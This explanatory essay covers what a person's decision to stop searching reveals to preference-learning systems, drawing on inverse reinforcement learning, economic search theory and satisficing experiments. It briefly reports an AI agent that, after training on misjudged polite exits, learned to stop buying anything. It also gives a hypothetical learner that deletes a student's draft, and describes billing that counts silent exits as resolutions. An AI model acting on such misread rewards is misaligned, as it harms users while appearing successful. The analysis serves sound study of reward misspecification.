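# What a person's decision to stop searching reveals to a preference-learning system

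## What a learner sees when someone stops searching

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that aims to infer what people want from how they behave. Much of that behaviour is searching. People look through flats, shoes, web pages or an assistant's successive answers, and at some point they stop. Software usually records when this happens, and a system that learns from behaviour has to interpret it. The person may have found what they wanted, which is the obvious interpretation, or they may have been tired or interrupted.

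The learner is the system that infers a person's preferences, and a stop is the observed end of that person's search, whether or not they chose an option. How much can the learner infer about the person's preferences from a stop, and what must it assume to do so?

### The flat hunter

A woman looking for a flat views them one at a time. Each is worth between 0 and 100 to her, with every value equally likely before she has been inside. She can go back to any flat she has already seen. The first is worth 65, and she carries on. The second is worth 82, and she stops searching and takes it.

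She is invented, and real flats do not come with numbers, but her two viewings are enough to define the terms. Search means looking at options one after another and learning something new from each. The search cost is the time, effort or money that one more look takes, measured on the same scale as the value of the flats, so a viewing with a cost of 2 cancels the gain from a flat worth 2 more. Her outside option is what she gets by leaving without choosing anything on offer, which here means staying in her current home. Recall means going back to an option from earlier in the search. Because she has recall, she risked only the cost of the second viewing when she carried on, since she could still take the first flat, worth 65, if the second was worse. A job applicant whose offers lapse the same evening cannot go back to them, and so also risks ending up with something worse by continuing to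 search.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Reward inference means estimating the reward function that best explains someone's observed behaviour. A reward function is a numerical statement of what a person wants. The flat hunter's would take in a flat's rent, size, noise and distance from her work and return a number such as 82. The best-known form of reward inference is inverse reinforcement learning, whose logic Skalse and Abate (2024) set out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The learner starts with a behavioural model, an account of how preferences produce actions, and inverts it by looking for the preferences that would have led someone who decides in the assumed way to do what this person did. Most such models treat people as optimal, or as optimal with some noise. The usual noisy version is the Boltzmann-rational model, in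 which people are exponentially more likely to choose better options.

The answer is then only as accurate as the model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. A learner that wrongly assumes the student overvalues the short term can do worse. It may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can have more of them.

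A learner that assumes nothing about how people decide cannot work out what they want, even with more data. Shah and colleagues repeat a short proof of this by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Any reward function can be paired with a decision procedure that produces exactly the observed behaviour whatever the reward is, and the pair fits perfectly however long the record is. For example, the flat hunter might always take the second flat she sees. Her stop would look the same as before but carry no information about her taste in flats.

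So the learner has to assume something about how the person decides. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification, meaning a mismatch between the learner's model of the person and how the person actually decides, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case standard, since they count a model as robust only if it keeps the error small for every reward function under consideration. A particular learner with a slightly wrong model may still make only a small error.

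Skalse and Abate point out that a system built only to imitate someone can use an inferred reward that doesn't match the person's intentions, as long as it helps with the imitation. A program that only predicts when flat hunters stop therefore doesn't need to identify why they stop, but one that is going to find this woman a flat does.

Stops are also awkward evidence compared with what reward learning usually uses. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two types of description. Each of these is a deliberate message to the learner, but the flat hunter stopped looking at flats without meaning to tell anyone anything.

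### Six causes, one entry in the log

Her log reads: viewed the first flat, viewed the second flat, took the second flat. At least six different stories end that way.

- She found the best option. The agent had only two flats to let, she saw both, and the second was better.
- She found one that was good enough. She had set out to take the first flat worth 80 or more, a way of searching that psychologists call satisficing.
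- Another look was not worth its cost. A third flat might have beaten 82, but the likely gain was too small to pay for the trip. (Economists give the name reservation utility to the value at which such a searcher is indifferent between keeping what she has and looking once more.)
- Fatigue had set in. Searching itself had raised her search cost, and a viewing that she would have shrugged off at ten in the morning was too much by four.
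- She gave up. She had been hoping for something worth 95, decided that no such flat was coming, and settled. In a worse week she might have given up and kept her outside option.
- Something interrupted her. Her landlord rang to say that she had to be out by Friday, so she signed for the better of the two flats she had seen.

The causes can also work together, as when a tired person is glad of a deadline.

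Suppose the learner is a letting service, and a third flat becomes available before she signs. The most useful thing for the service to do next depends on why she stopped searching, but its log is the same whatever the reason. If she stopped because she had seen everything on offer, she would want to hear about the new flat. If 80 was her standard, she has no use for the call. If she was weighing the effort of another viewing against the likely benefit, a video tour might interest her where a trip across town would not. If she was tired, she would prefer to hear about the flat tomorrow. If she gave up, she did so because of a belief about the market, and the new flat may show that the belief was wrong.

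In nearly all of these stories, she presumably prefers the second flat to the first, because both were open to her and she took the second. That inference rests on her choice between the two flats. In deciding to stop, she weighed the 82 against flats she never saw, so what her stopping reveals depends on what she expected of those flats and how much time, effort or money it would have taken to see them.

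Studies of real searchers suggest that people stop for varied reasons. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) examined web searches that people abandoned without selecting a result, and asked them why at the moment they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one abandonment in five had nothing to do with it. A learner that took every abandonment as a judgement of the results, favourable or not, would be wrong about that fifth. For longer tasks spread over several sittings, *Stopped yet Completed* (2024) followed 25 people by diary and found six main reasons for ending a session. The reasons varied with the type of information people had found, so what a person was looking at before stopping may be some evidence of why they stopped. On phones, the cause can lie outside the search. *What's interrupting your search?* cites earlier findings that people often postponed a search because they had no internet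 connection or were on a bus or train.

### What the log holds and what it leaves out

In a favourable case, the learner has the items the person saw, their order, the time spent on each, the final choice if there was one, and any later return. Some systems also record finer detail, such as the cursor movements, scrolling and clicks that *Leaving So Soon?* used, along with the rest of the session, to predict with good accuracy why people had abandoned a search. But most software records only which items appeared on the screen, so the learner may not know which ones the person looked at.

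The learner has the details of the two flats, such as rent and floor area. The 65 and the 82 are part of what it is trying to infer. It also can't see the flat hunter's expectations about the next flat, her search cost, or her mood. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for adapting an assistant to its user, makes the same division for chatbots. No algorithm can observe a user's satisfaction with an answer, because it exists in the user's judgment, and behaviour gives only indirect evidence of it.

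A learner often has to infer even that a search has stopped. A signed lease is a clear ending, but most searches end with inactivity, and someone has to decide how long a gap counts as a stop. Analysts of web logs commonly use 25 or 30 minutes. Ye and Wilson (2014), in *A User Defined Taxonomy of Factors that Divide Online Information Retrieval Sessions*, compared that rule with people's own accounts. Twenty participants marked where each session began and ended on printouts of their browsing histories, 10,000 entries in all, and identified 847 sessions. A cut-off of about 25 minutes would have separated only 35 percent of them. It would also have wrongly split the 62 sessions that contained a break of more than an hour. The sample was small, and everyone in it was between 18 and 30 and came from one British university, so the exact percentage may not hold for other groups. Still, these errors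 make a fixed cut-off an unreliable way to tell when someone has stopped searching.

People rarely rate an assistant's answers, even when they can do it with a click. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6 percent of about 36,000 turns. Nam and colleagues therefore tried to infer satisfaction from the tone of the developer's next message, and found a positive or negative signal in roughly 8 percent of turns. This method can't be used on the answer at which a person stops, because no message follows it. About a third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer, so they gave the method nothing to read.

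### Stops at scale

Software applies the same reading to every stop, so a misreading can affect many customers, whereas a human letting agent who misreads a client loses only that client. Some companies now charge based on such readings. Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent named Fin that answers questions from other businesses' customers. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company's billing page, a business pays $0.99 when Fin resolves a conversation. A customer can confirm the resolution by writing something like "That helped". If the customer leaves after Fin's answer without asking for more help, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" and charges the same price. In one of Sher's examples, a customer asks for running shoes under $100, browses Fin's recommendations, and expresses no dissatisfaction. Intercom counts that as a resolution whether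 or not the customer found any shoes.

The page also covers customers who leave because they are frustrated with the answer. Intercom counts these as assumed resolutions too, and charges for them unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the customer to a human. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, Intercom counts the conversation as abandoned and doesn't charge. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. These rules exclude some cases where the customer stopped without being helped, but Intercom still charges when a customer leaves annoyed without showing it and never returns.

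This convention may work well for billing, since both parties can read the terms, but training a model is a more demanding use. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Fin was resolving 2 million queries a week and that Intercom had built reinforcement learning systems on real resolution outcomes. The company had said on Fin's website that every resolved interaction was a future chance for the agent to improve, and Doyle (2025), writing for Intercom, confirms that it trains its models on de-identified logs of Fin's conversations. If "resolved" has the same meaning in training as on the invoice, some of the quiet failures are treated as successes in training.

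Other companies read the same event differently. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an Amazon system that searches an AI agent's records for signs of failure, and lists session abandonment, alongside the thumbs-down, as an explicit signal of dissatisfaction. By contrast, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats less time in the product as often a sign that it worked, and puts the emphasis on whether people leave "having done what [they] came for". OpenAI also takes regular return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, whereas Intercom takes a customer's return to a conversation for more help as evidence that the first answer failed. Both may be right about their own users, but the log doesn't show why someone left or came back.

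In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model agent practise buying things in a simulated shop. Each night, the agent trained on the attempts that a second model had judged successful from the shopper's reaction alone. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave that reaction its top score. In three of five runs, the agent trained on one to three of these polite exits on the first night, and by the next day its exam score had fallen from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3. It had almost stopped buying anything, and it never recovered. The other two runs reached scores of 55 and 57.

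These results show that a few misread stops can be enough to ruin a small model that learns from its own accepted attempts, but Kongsilp designed the shoppers, so the results don't show how often real people give up politely. A later version of the judge first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. With that version, four of five runs were between 53 and 60 on day 14, but those four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60 because they had too few examples to learn from, even though the examples were clean.

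## Stopping because another look is not worth its cost

Economists usually assume that people stop searching when another look would cost more than it is likely to gain them. That assumption leads to an exact rule for when to stop. Given what a person expected to find, a preference-learning system can use this rule to infer from their decision to stop what another look must have cost them.

### From price quotes to Pandora's boxes

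Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, used "search" to mean getting quotes from several sellers to find the best price. Prices vary even for identical goods. In February 1959, Chicago dealers were asking between $2,350 and $2,515 for the same Chevrolet. Each extra quote saves the buyer money on average, but less than the one before. If half of all sellers ask $2 and half ask $3, a buyer pays $2.50 on average with one quote, $2.25 with two, and about $2.13 with three. Stigler took the main cost of a quote to be the buyer's time. A buyer does best to stop searching when the expected saving from one more quote has fallen to the cost of getting it.

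Burdett and Judd (1983), in *Equilibrium Price Dispersion*, call this a model of nonsequential search. The buyer decides in advance how many quotes to get, then takes the cheapest. A flat hunter who searched this way would have decided on two viewings before leaving home, and would have gone to the second even if the first flat had been worth 99 to her. Her decision to stop would depend on her search cost but not on what she found.

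McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, instead let the searcher decide after each offer whether to accept it or keep looking. His job seeker knows the spread of wages for people with her skills and pays a fixed cost for each offer. Her best policy is to accept the first offer above a critical number, at which the cost of generating another offer equals the expected gain from it. If search is so expensive that this number falls below what she gets by staying out of work, she should not look for a job at all, which is how McCall explained "discouraged workers".

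McCall's offers all come from the same distribution, so his job seeker never has to choose where to look first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) adds that choice. The searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and an unknown reward drawn from its own known distribution. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes. When she stops, she keeps either her outside option or the best reward she has found, with no extra charge for going back to an earlier box.

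Weitzman showed that Pandora needs only one number for each box, its reservation utility (he called it a reservation price), and that she can calculate it without considering the other boxes. Ursu, Seiler and Honka (2023), in *The Sequential Search Model*, set out the best policy as three rules:

- Order: open the boxes in decreasing order of reservation utility.
- Stopping: stop when the best reward so far is higher than the reservation utility of every closed box.
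- Choice: take the best reward found, or the outside option if that is better.

The best option to try first can be the one that looks worse. In Weitzman's example, a firm has two research projects, alpha and omega, and will use the results of only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves the firm either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper, safer and better on average, yet the firm should try omega first. Without the delays and interest in Weitzman's version, omega has a reservation utility of 140 and alpha has one of 70. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains that a searcher who opens the better-looking box first will go on to open the other one whatever she finds. If the firm starts with omega, it saves alpha's fee of 15 whenever omega succeeds. It ends up with 78 on average,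 against 75 if it starts with alpha. Delays and interest narrow the gap to 56.3 against 55.9, but omega still comes first.

A learner shouldn't treat the order in which someone looks at options as a ranking of how much she expects to like them. She may start with a long shot because a success would end the search.

### The reservation utility

Suppose that the flat hunter holds a flat worth z and is considering one more viewing. A worse flat would gain her nothing, and a better one would gain her the difference. Her reservation utility is the z at which the expected gain equals the search cost c:

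E[max(u − z, 0)] = c

Here u is the value that she will find when she looks. In her market, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The next flat beats z with probability (100 − z)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − z)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain:

(100 − z)²/200 = c

so z = 100 − √(200c). The table applies this to three search costs, assuming that there are always more flats to see.

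| Search cost | Reservation utility | Chance that the next flat is good enough | Average number of viewings | What she does at 65, then 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10% | 10 | Turns down both |
| 2 | 80 | 20% | 5 | Turns down 65, takes 82 |
| 8 | 60 | 40% | 2.5 | Takes 65 |

Only the middle row matches her log, though someone satisficing with a standard of 80 would leave the same one.

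To decide whether to stop, she needs to consider only the next viewing, even if she could plan several. If her best flat so far is above z, the next viewing isn't worth its cost. Her best flat can't get worse, so later viewings are worth no more than the next one, and a series of them isn't worth its cost either. If her best flat is below z, one more viewing is worth its cost even if she stops after it. Weitzman proved that looking one step ahead is also enough when the boxes differ.

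Weitzman pointed out that changing the distribution below z doesn't change z. If half of the flats worth less than z turned out to be uninhabitable, the flat hunter would still stop at the same point, so a learner can't infer from her stopping rule how much she dislikes bad flats.

### Running the rule backwards

When the flat hunter carried on at 65, her expected gain from a second viewing was 35²/200, or about 6.1. The viewing can't have cost her more than that, or she would have stayed with the first flat. When she stopped at 82, her expected gain from a third viewing was 18²/200, or about 1.6, so a third viewing would have cost her at least that much. Her search cost is therefore between about 1.6 and 6.1. For anyone who follows the rule, continuing puts an upper bound on the search cost and stopping puts a lower bound.

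Some of these bounds are much more useful than others. If she had stopped at 99, the learner could conclude only that a viewing cost her at least 0.005, which is little use. If she had stopped at 40, the bound would be 18. De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest derived bounds on search costs for people shopping for books online, and tested the model by checking whether the bounds from a person's different shopping trips were consistent.

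The bounds also depend on the assumption that she decided after each viewing. Suppose instead that she fixed the number in advance, as in Stigler's model, and that her current home is worth 0 to her. The best of one, two or three flats is worth 50, 66.7 or 75 on average, so the second viewing adds 16.7 and the third adds 8.3. She would plan exactly two viewings only if each cost her between 8.3 and 16.7. That range doesn't overlap with the first one, although the log is the same.

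Her stop is also poor evidence that the second flat is better than the ones she never saw. Each unseen flat has an 18 percent chance of beating 82, so if there are ten more on the market, the chance that at least one is better is about 86 percent. She can still be right to stop. If each viewing costs 2, finding a better flat would take an average of five to six viewings and cost about 11, while the average improvement would be only 9. A learner that recorded her stop as a preference for the second flat over all ten unseen ones would probably be wrong about at least one of them.

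So far the search cost has been the only unknown, but the learner also has to infer how much she values each flat. If the search cost were known to be 2 per viewing, the learner could use the same inequalities to infer that the first flat was worth at most 80 to her and the second at least 80. Without the search cost, it can't determine whether she kept looking because that cost was low or because she disliked the first flat. Koulayev (2014) needed extra data to resolve this ambiguity in *Search for differentiated products*.

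### When the assumptions fail

Ursu and colleagues list three assumptions behind the rules: the searcher knows the distribution of values, one look reveals everything about an option, and the value of one option carries no information about the others.

People can be wrong about the distribution. Suppose the flat hunter believes that a flat's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90. At 82, she then expects to gain only 8²/180, or about 0.36, from another viewing, so she will stop even if a viewing costs her just 0.5. A learner that assumes she knows the true range will infer that her search cost is at least 1.6, which is more than three times too high. McCall showed that a job seeker who overrates her prospects searches for too long, and one who underrates them stops too early or never starts. A learner that ignores these beliefs would underestimate the optimist's search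 cost and overestimate the pessimist's.

People also learn about a market by searching it. Stigler left that problem "for others to explore", and McCall sketched a version in which the job seeker revises her beliefs after every offer. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices are still optimal for a large class of learning rules. But these prices change with what the searcher finds, so a preference-learning system can't use one fixed z for the whole search.

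One sign that people learn about the options as they search is that they go back to earlier ones. If the flat hunter knows the distribution, her search cost is constant and all the flats look alike in advance, she should never return to an earlier flat until she has seen every one, because a flat that is good enough now was good enough when she first saw it. De los Santos and colleagues found that many online book shoppers went back to an earlier store before they had visited every store. This is evidence against the model in which shoppers know the distribution of prices, but not against sequential search in general. If shoppers are learning about prices as they go, a disappointing second store can make the first one look acceptable.

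The second assumption, that one look reveals everything, fails if a viewing gives only a rough impression. The flat hunter can then stop, move on, or visit the same flat again. Ursu, Wang and Chintagunta (2018) modelled this kind of search in *Search Duration*, using data on people choosing restaurants online. People searched for a considerable time even when they looked at few restaurants, and they were more likely to choose the ones they had looked at for longer. So a learner that only counts the options someone viewed may mistake a long, careful search for a short one.

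The rules also require her to view a flat before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, dropped that requirement and found that both the order of search and the stopping rule may change. A searcher who takes an option unseen saves the cost of a look but risks disappointment. If someone signs for a flat based only on its photographs, a viewing may have been expensive, or it may just have been unlikely to change her mind.

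Options are often related, too. If the second and third flats are in the same building and the second is noisy, she may cross off the third without seeing it. A learner that treats the flats as independent would attribute her decision to search cost. Weitzman thought it plausible that people should look early at options that resemble many others, because they learn more from them, but he saw no simple rule for this except in the most elementary cases.

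Zhang (2025), in *Estimating Sequential Search Models Based on a Partial Ranking Representation*, spells out another assumption that Weitzman left implicit: the options a person hasn't yet chosen stay available on the same terms. Rising search costs violate this assumption, and so do rival tenants. If the first flat was about to go to someone else and the agent had only one other, the flat hunter gave up a flat worth 65 for one worth 50 on average by carrying on. A limit on the number of looks can also change which option should come first. In Weitzman's example, a firm with time for only one project should choose alpha, even though it should start with omega when it can try both.

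Weitzman called many of his assumptions unrealistic and wrote that his rule "does not readily generalize". He still felt that something like the rule should be part of any good way of searching, though he admitted this might be wishful thinking.

### The search as a ranking of actions

To fit the model to real logs, a learner must calculate the probability of each log, given a guess about the person's tastes and search costs. Koiso and Otani (2024), in *An MPEC Estimator for the Sequential Search Model*, write this as the probability that four conditions hold together: she looked in the right order, was right to continue each time she did, was right to stop, and chose the best option she had seen. The condition on continuing causes most of the difficulty because it depends on the best value she had found by then, which isn't in the log. Researchers therefore have to average over all the values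 she might have found at each step, usually by simulation, which is slow and awkward to program.

Zhang described the same behaviour more simply by treating viewing a flat and taking it as separate actions. The value of viewing a flat is its reservation utility, and the value of taking it is whatever the flat turned out to be worth. Zhang proved that a search follows Weitzman's rules if and only if it fits a partial ranking of all the actions available to the searcher at any point.

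Suppose that the agent's descriptions make three flats look different, and that their reservation utilities are 90, 84 and 75. The flat hunter views the first and finds that it is worth 65, views the second and finds that it is worth 82, and takes the second. Her full ranking of actions is:

1. View the first flat (90)
2. View the second flat (84)
3. Take the second flat (82)
4. View the third flat (75)
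5. Take the first flat (65)

The learner can infer only part of this from the log. Viewing the first flat ranks above viewing the second. The two things she could have done but didn't, viewing the third flat and taking the first, both rank below viewing the second and below taking it. Neither can therefore be worth more than the lower of the second flat's two values, which Zhang calls the core value and which is 82 here. If she had gone back and taken the first flat instead, the learner would also know that taking it ranked below viewing the second, because otherwise she would not have viewed the second.

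In this ranking, she stops because she prefers taking the second flat to going to see the third. The 75 is the value of going to look, after subtracting the cost of the trip. The third flat itself might be worth 95.

The ranking makes the calculation easier because, for any given core value, the values of the flats she saw and rejected no longer depend on the rest of the sequence. The learner can therefore compute the probability of the whole log in small steps, using existing methods for ranked data. For the standard model, Zhang reports modest gains in accuracy and a much simpler program. The approach also helps when a log is incomplete, such as when a shop recorded only what someone bought, or which items they viewed but not in what order. The learner can still use what remains of the ranking, whereas earlier methods often had to simulate every path the person might have taken. Zhang also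 extends the ranking to other actions, such as loading another page of results or returning a product.

The ranking gives the same probabilities as Weitzman's rules, so it can't correct a wrong assumption about how the person searches. It still requires the options to be independent and to stay available on the same terms. If seeing the first flat changes what she expects of the third, the learner can compare only actions that were available to her at the same moment. Zhang's method does not cover people who learn about the market as they search.

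## Stopping because an option is good enough

A searcher who weighs the benefit of looking further against the time, effort or money it takes has to calculate her threshold from those amounts and from what she expects of unseen options. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations when facing complicated choices. He proposed a simpler process in which people look at the options one at a time, class each as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and take the first satisfactory one. This is called satisficing, and the lowest value that counts as satisfactory is the aspiration level.

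A flat hunter who satisfices by taking the first flat she rates at least 80 leaves the same log as one who keeps looking only while the expected gain from another viewing exceeds its cost of 2. But the satisficer's standard may have nothing to do with what a viewing costs her, so a learner can't infer that cost from it.

### Simon's proposal

Simon's main example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An economist might object that $25,000 is better than $16,000, so the seller should not treat both as just satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may receive offers one at a time and have to answer each before the next arrives, so he only needs to know whether to accept the current one. Similarly, a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move would also win.

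People often care about several things at once and may have no common scale for comparing them. Simon mentions someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. Such a person can set a minimum for each and accept the first job that meets them all. Someone who looks for a flat this way will reject one with a superb kitchen if the rent is slightly over her limit. A learner that assumes she trades kitchen quality against rent will estimate an exchange rate that she doesn't have.

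Simon suggested, as a "vague principle", that the aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't. Someone who starts with an unrealistic standard will therefore lower it until something passes. People can also respond to a run of bad options by widening their search, and Simon thought that more persistent people would rely more on this than on lowering their standards. After five bad viewings, the flat hunter might settle for a 70 or start looking in another part of town.

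In an appendix, Simon worked out the best price for the house seller to hold out for each day. This price equals what the seller can expect to get if he does not sell today and sets his later prices as well as possible. To calculate it, he needs almost complete information about the offers still to come. Simon thought that a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust his price until he received an offer he could accept.

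### Why final choices cannot test it

In the university lecture *Search and Satisficing*, Dean (2017) explains why a record of what people chose and what else was available can't show whether they satisfice.

Suppose an estate agent always shows flats in the same order: one worth 82 to the flat hunter, then one worth 95, then one worth 70. If her standard is 80, she takes the 82 whenever it is available, the 95 only when the 82 has gone, and the 70 only when both have gone. These choices are consistent and look like those of someone who always picks her favourite, so a learner would wrongly infer that she prefers the 82 to the 95.

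If the order in which a person sees the options can change from one search to the next, satisficing is compatible with any choices, because every option could have been good enough and she could have taken the first one she saw. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, attribute this difficulty to incomplete search. Someone who takes one option over another may prefer it, or may not have known the other was there.

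They therefore proposed collecting "choice-process data", which records how a person's provisional choice changes while she is deciding. Dean compares this to following someone around a stereo shop and repeatedly asking which stereo they would buy if they had to choose now. If the shopper is satisficing, each change of mind should be to a better stereo. The shopper should also keep looking until she finds a stereo that reaches a certain level of value, and then stop.

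### Paying people for their provisional choices

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) tested both predictions in the laboratory. They asked students to choose between amounts of money, so that the researchers would know which option was best. To make the students search, they wrote each amount as a sum in words, like "seven plus three minus two". Each screen contained 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option had either three or seven additions and subtractions. The average option was worth about $4 and none was worth more than $35. The students saw a graph of the distribution of values beforehand, so they didn't have to learn what was available as they searched.

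In the standard version, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit and could change their selection until they submitted it. They missed the best option almost 38 percent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17 percent of the most they could have won. They missed it in 7 percent of rounds when the options were ten simple sums and in 65 percent when the options were 40 complex sums.

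A second version, with 76 students, produced the choice-process data. Students had up to two minutes and could change their selection as often as they liked. The experimenters paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, and told them which moment only after the round. Students therefore had a reason to keep the best sum they had found so far selected at all times, and 58 of the 76 said afterwards that they had always done so.

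When the students changed their selection, they nearly always switched to a larger sum. Only about 10 percent of rounds contained a switch to a smaller one. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the students looked at every sum but added badly. Caplin and colleagues fitted a model based on that explanation and found that it required very large errors, which would have produced many more switches to smaller sums. Even with those errors, the model predicted that students would miss the best of 40 complex sums 44 percent of the time, but they missed it 81 percent of the time.

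The experimenters also had to decide when a student had stopped searching. A student who made no more selections might have run out of time or kept checking sums without finding a better one. Caplin and colleagues therefore counted a stop only if the student made no further selection, pressed the submit button in time, and had selected something other than the best sum on the screen. They added the last condition because a student who had already selected the best sum could have checked all the others without changing selection. A letting service can't apply this test to its own logs, since it would have to know which flat was best for the customer.

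They then estimated one threshold for each combination of set size and complexity, allowing for some randomness each time a student decided whether to go on. They left out eight students whose switches they couldn't clearly distinguish from random clicking.

| Options on the screen | Threshold, simple sums | Threshold, complex sums | Decisions that fit, simple sums | Decisions that fit, complex sums |
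|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 | 90% | 81% |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 | 87% | 78% |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 | 82% | 78% |

Overall, the thresholds correctly describe about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and about 78 percent with complex ones, compared with 50 percent for stopping at random. A rule of searching for a fixed time does much worse than the thresholds. Students who found a large amount straight away stopped quickly, and those who changed their selection most often took the longest.

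This is good evidence that the students decided when to stop based on what they had found, but it is weaker evidence about any particular student, because the thresholds are averages and a few students followed them very poorly. Some of the estimates also rest on few stops. With ten simple sums, students missed the best sum in about 11 percent of 123 rounds, so at most 14 of those rounds could count as stops, compared with about 130 rounds with 40 complex sums.

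### Satisficing or weighing costs?

Dean's lecture derives satisficing as the best policy for someone who knows the distribution and faces a constant cost per look. That searcher and a satisficer with a fixed standard both use a fixed threshold, so even a thousand stops under the same conditions can't tell them apart. A change in conditions might reveal the difference. If a video tour halved the cost of a viewing from 2 to 1, the flat hunter who weighs costs would raise her threshold from 80 to about 86. She would then keep looking after seeing the flat worth 82, while a satisficer with a fixed standard of 80 would take it.

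Caplin and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a student who finds each sum an effort, and compared it with the estimated thresholds. Harder sums should lower the threshold, because checking each option takes more effort. The estimated thresholds were indeed lower for harder sums at every set size.

The estimated thresholds rose steadily with the number of options on the screen, from $9.54 to $15.54 for simple sums. That number should make no difference, because the next sum takes the same effort and has the same chance of being an improvement whether five or 35 others remain.

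The random payment moment should also make the best threshold fall during a round, because further searching became less likely to affect the student's payment as the round went on. A look that costs c and has a probability J of still counting effectively costs c/J, which rises as J falls. In the standard version, every look counts, so J stays at 1 and the best threshold is constant.

To test for a falling threshold, the experimenters compared sums at which a student stopped with sums that the same student passed over. If the threshold can only fall, a sum that ended one search early must be worth more than a sum passed over later in another. This prediction failed in 32 percent of the comparisons. If the threshold is fixed, the prediction applies regardless of timing, so there are more comparisons to check, and it failed in only 24 percent of them. Caplin and colleagues concluded that there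 was no evidence of a decline. However, they found lower thresholds with random payment than in the standard version in four of the six combinations, as the cost-weighing account predicts, though the differences were mostly small.

The effect of set size could badly mislead a learner that assumes people weigh effort against money. In the standard version, the estimated thresholds for simple sums were $10.05, $11.73 and $16.38 in sets of 10, 20 and 40. For someone who cares only about money and effort, these thresholds imply that the effort of working out one more sum is equivalent to losing about 32, 21 and 6 cents respectively. The learner would conclude that the students found arithmetic about five times as tiresome in the set of 10 as in the set of 40, even though the sums were equally hard.

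Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were satisficing for Simon's reason, using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings instead of adjusting their search to each one. In everyday life, people may search longer when there are more options because they are also finding out what is available. The students may have brought that habit into the laboratory, where they didn't need it. They may also have searched too much in large sets, perhaps because people feel more regret when they choose from many options.

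Part of the rise could come from how the experimenters identified stops. The chance that a set of ten sums contains one worth more than $15.54 is only about 19 percent, so a student with a standard that high would usually go through the whole set. She would count as having stopped only if she missed the best sum and ended up with a smaller one, which would make her standard look lower than it was. This would happen less often with 40 sums, because more of those sets contain a sum that meets her standard.

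Simon's adjustment principle fits the estimates better than a constant aspiration level does. Standards fell when good options were harder to identify and rose when there were more of them. But the principle is so loose that few results could have contradicted it.

### Later tests

Other researchers have tested satisficing by recording what people look at. In *A Satisficing Choice Model*, Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012) recorded both search and choice in an experiment. Their model requires a product to be acceptable on every feature, as in Simon's example of the jobs, so a strength in one can't make up for a weakness in another. The results supported the satisficing stopping rule, and the model predicted new choices better than a standard one in which people weigh all the options. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found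 a stopping rule with features of both satisficing and optimal search.

Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, wrote satisficing as a formula that researchers can fit to ordinary choice data. An option of value v is good enough with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(τ − v))

where τ is the threshold. The probability that someone takes the third option is then p₃(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), because the first two must have failed. If nothing passes, the person falls back on another rule, such as taking the best of the lot. The order of the options can matter enormously. In one of their examples, five options have values from −2 to 2 and the threshold is −3. People take the best option 99 percent of the time if they see it first, and almost never if they see it last.

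Sandorf and colleagues tried the model on people in the UK choosing wine. One group of 424 people could reveal up to nine bottles one at a time, or buy nothing. In almost 60 percent of their choices, they took the last option they had revealed while others were still hidden, as a satisficer would. But in just over half of those cases, they declined to buy without revealing a single bottle, and may not have been searching at all. That leaves a little over a quarter of all choices as plausible cases of satisficing.

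Adding a threshold improved the model's fit modestly for this group. It made almost no difference for three other groups, who saw all the bottles together, after the model allowed for people's tendency to choose bottles further to the left. Those people may not have been satisficing, or they may not have looked at the bottles from left to right, which the researchers had to assume they did.

However, a small improvement in fit isn't strong evidence against satisficing. Sandorf and colleagues also simulated shoppers who did satisfice and chose the best option when none met their threshold. Even for these shoppers, adding the threshold to the model increased the share of correctly predicted choices by at most about 8 percent. A learner that compares the two models only by how well they predict choices may find little difference between them, although they imply different things about what the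 person wants.
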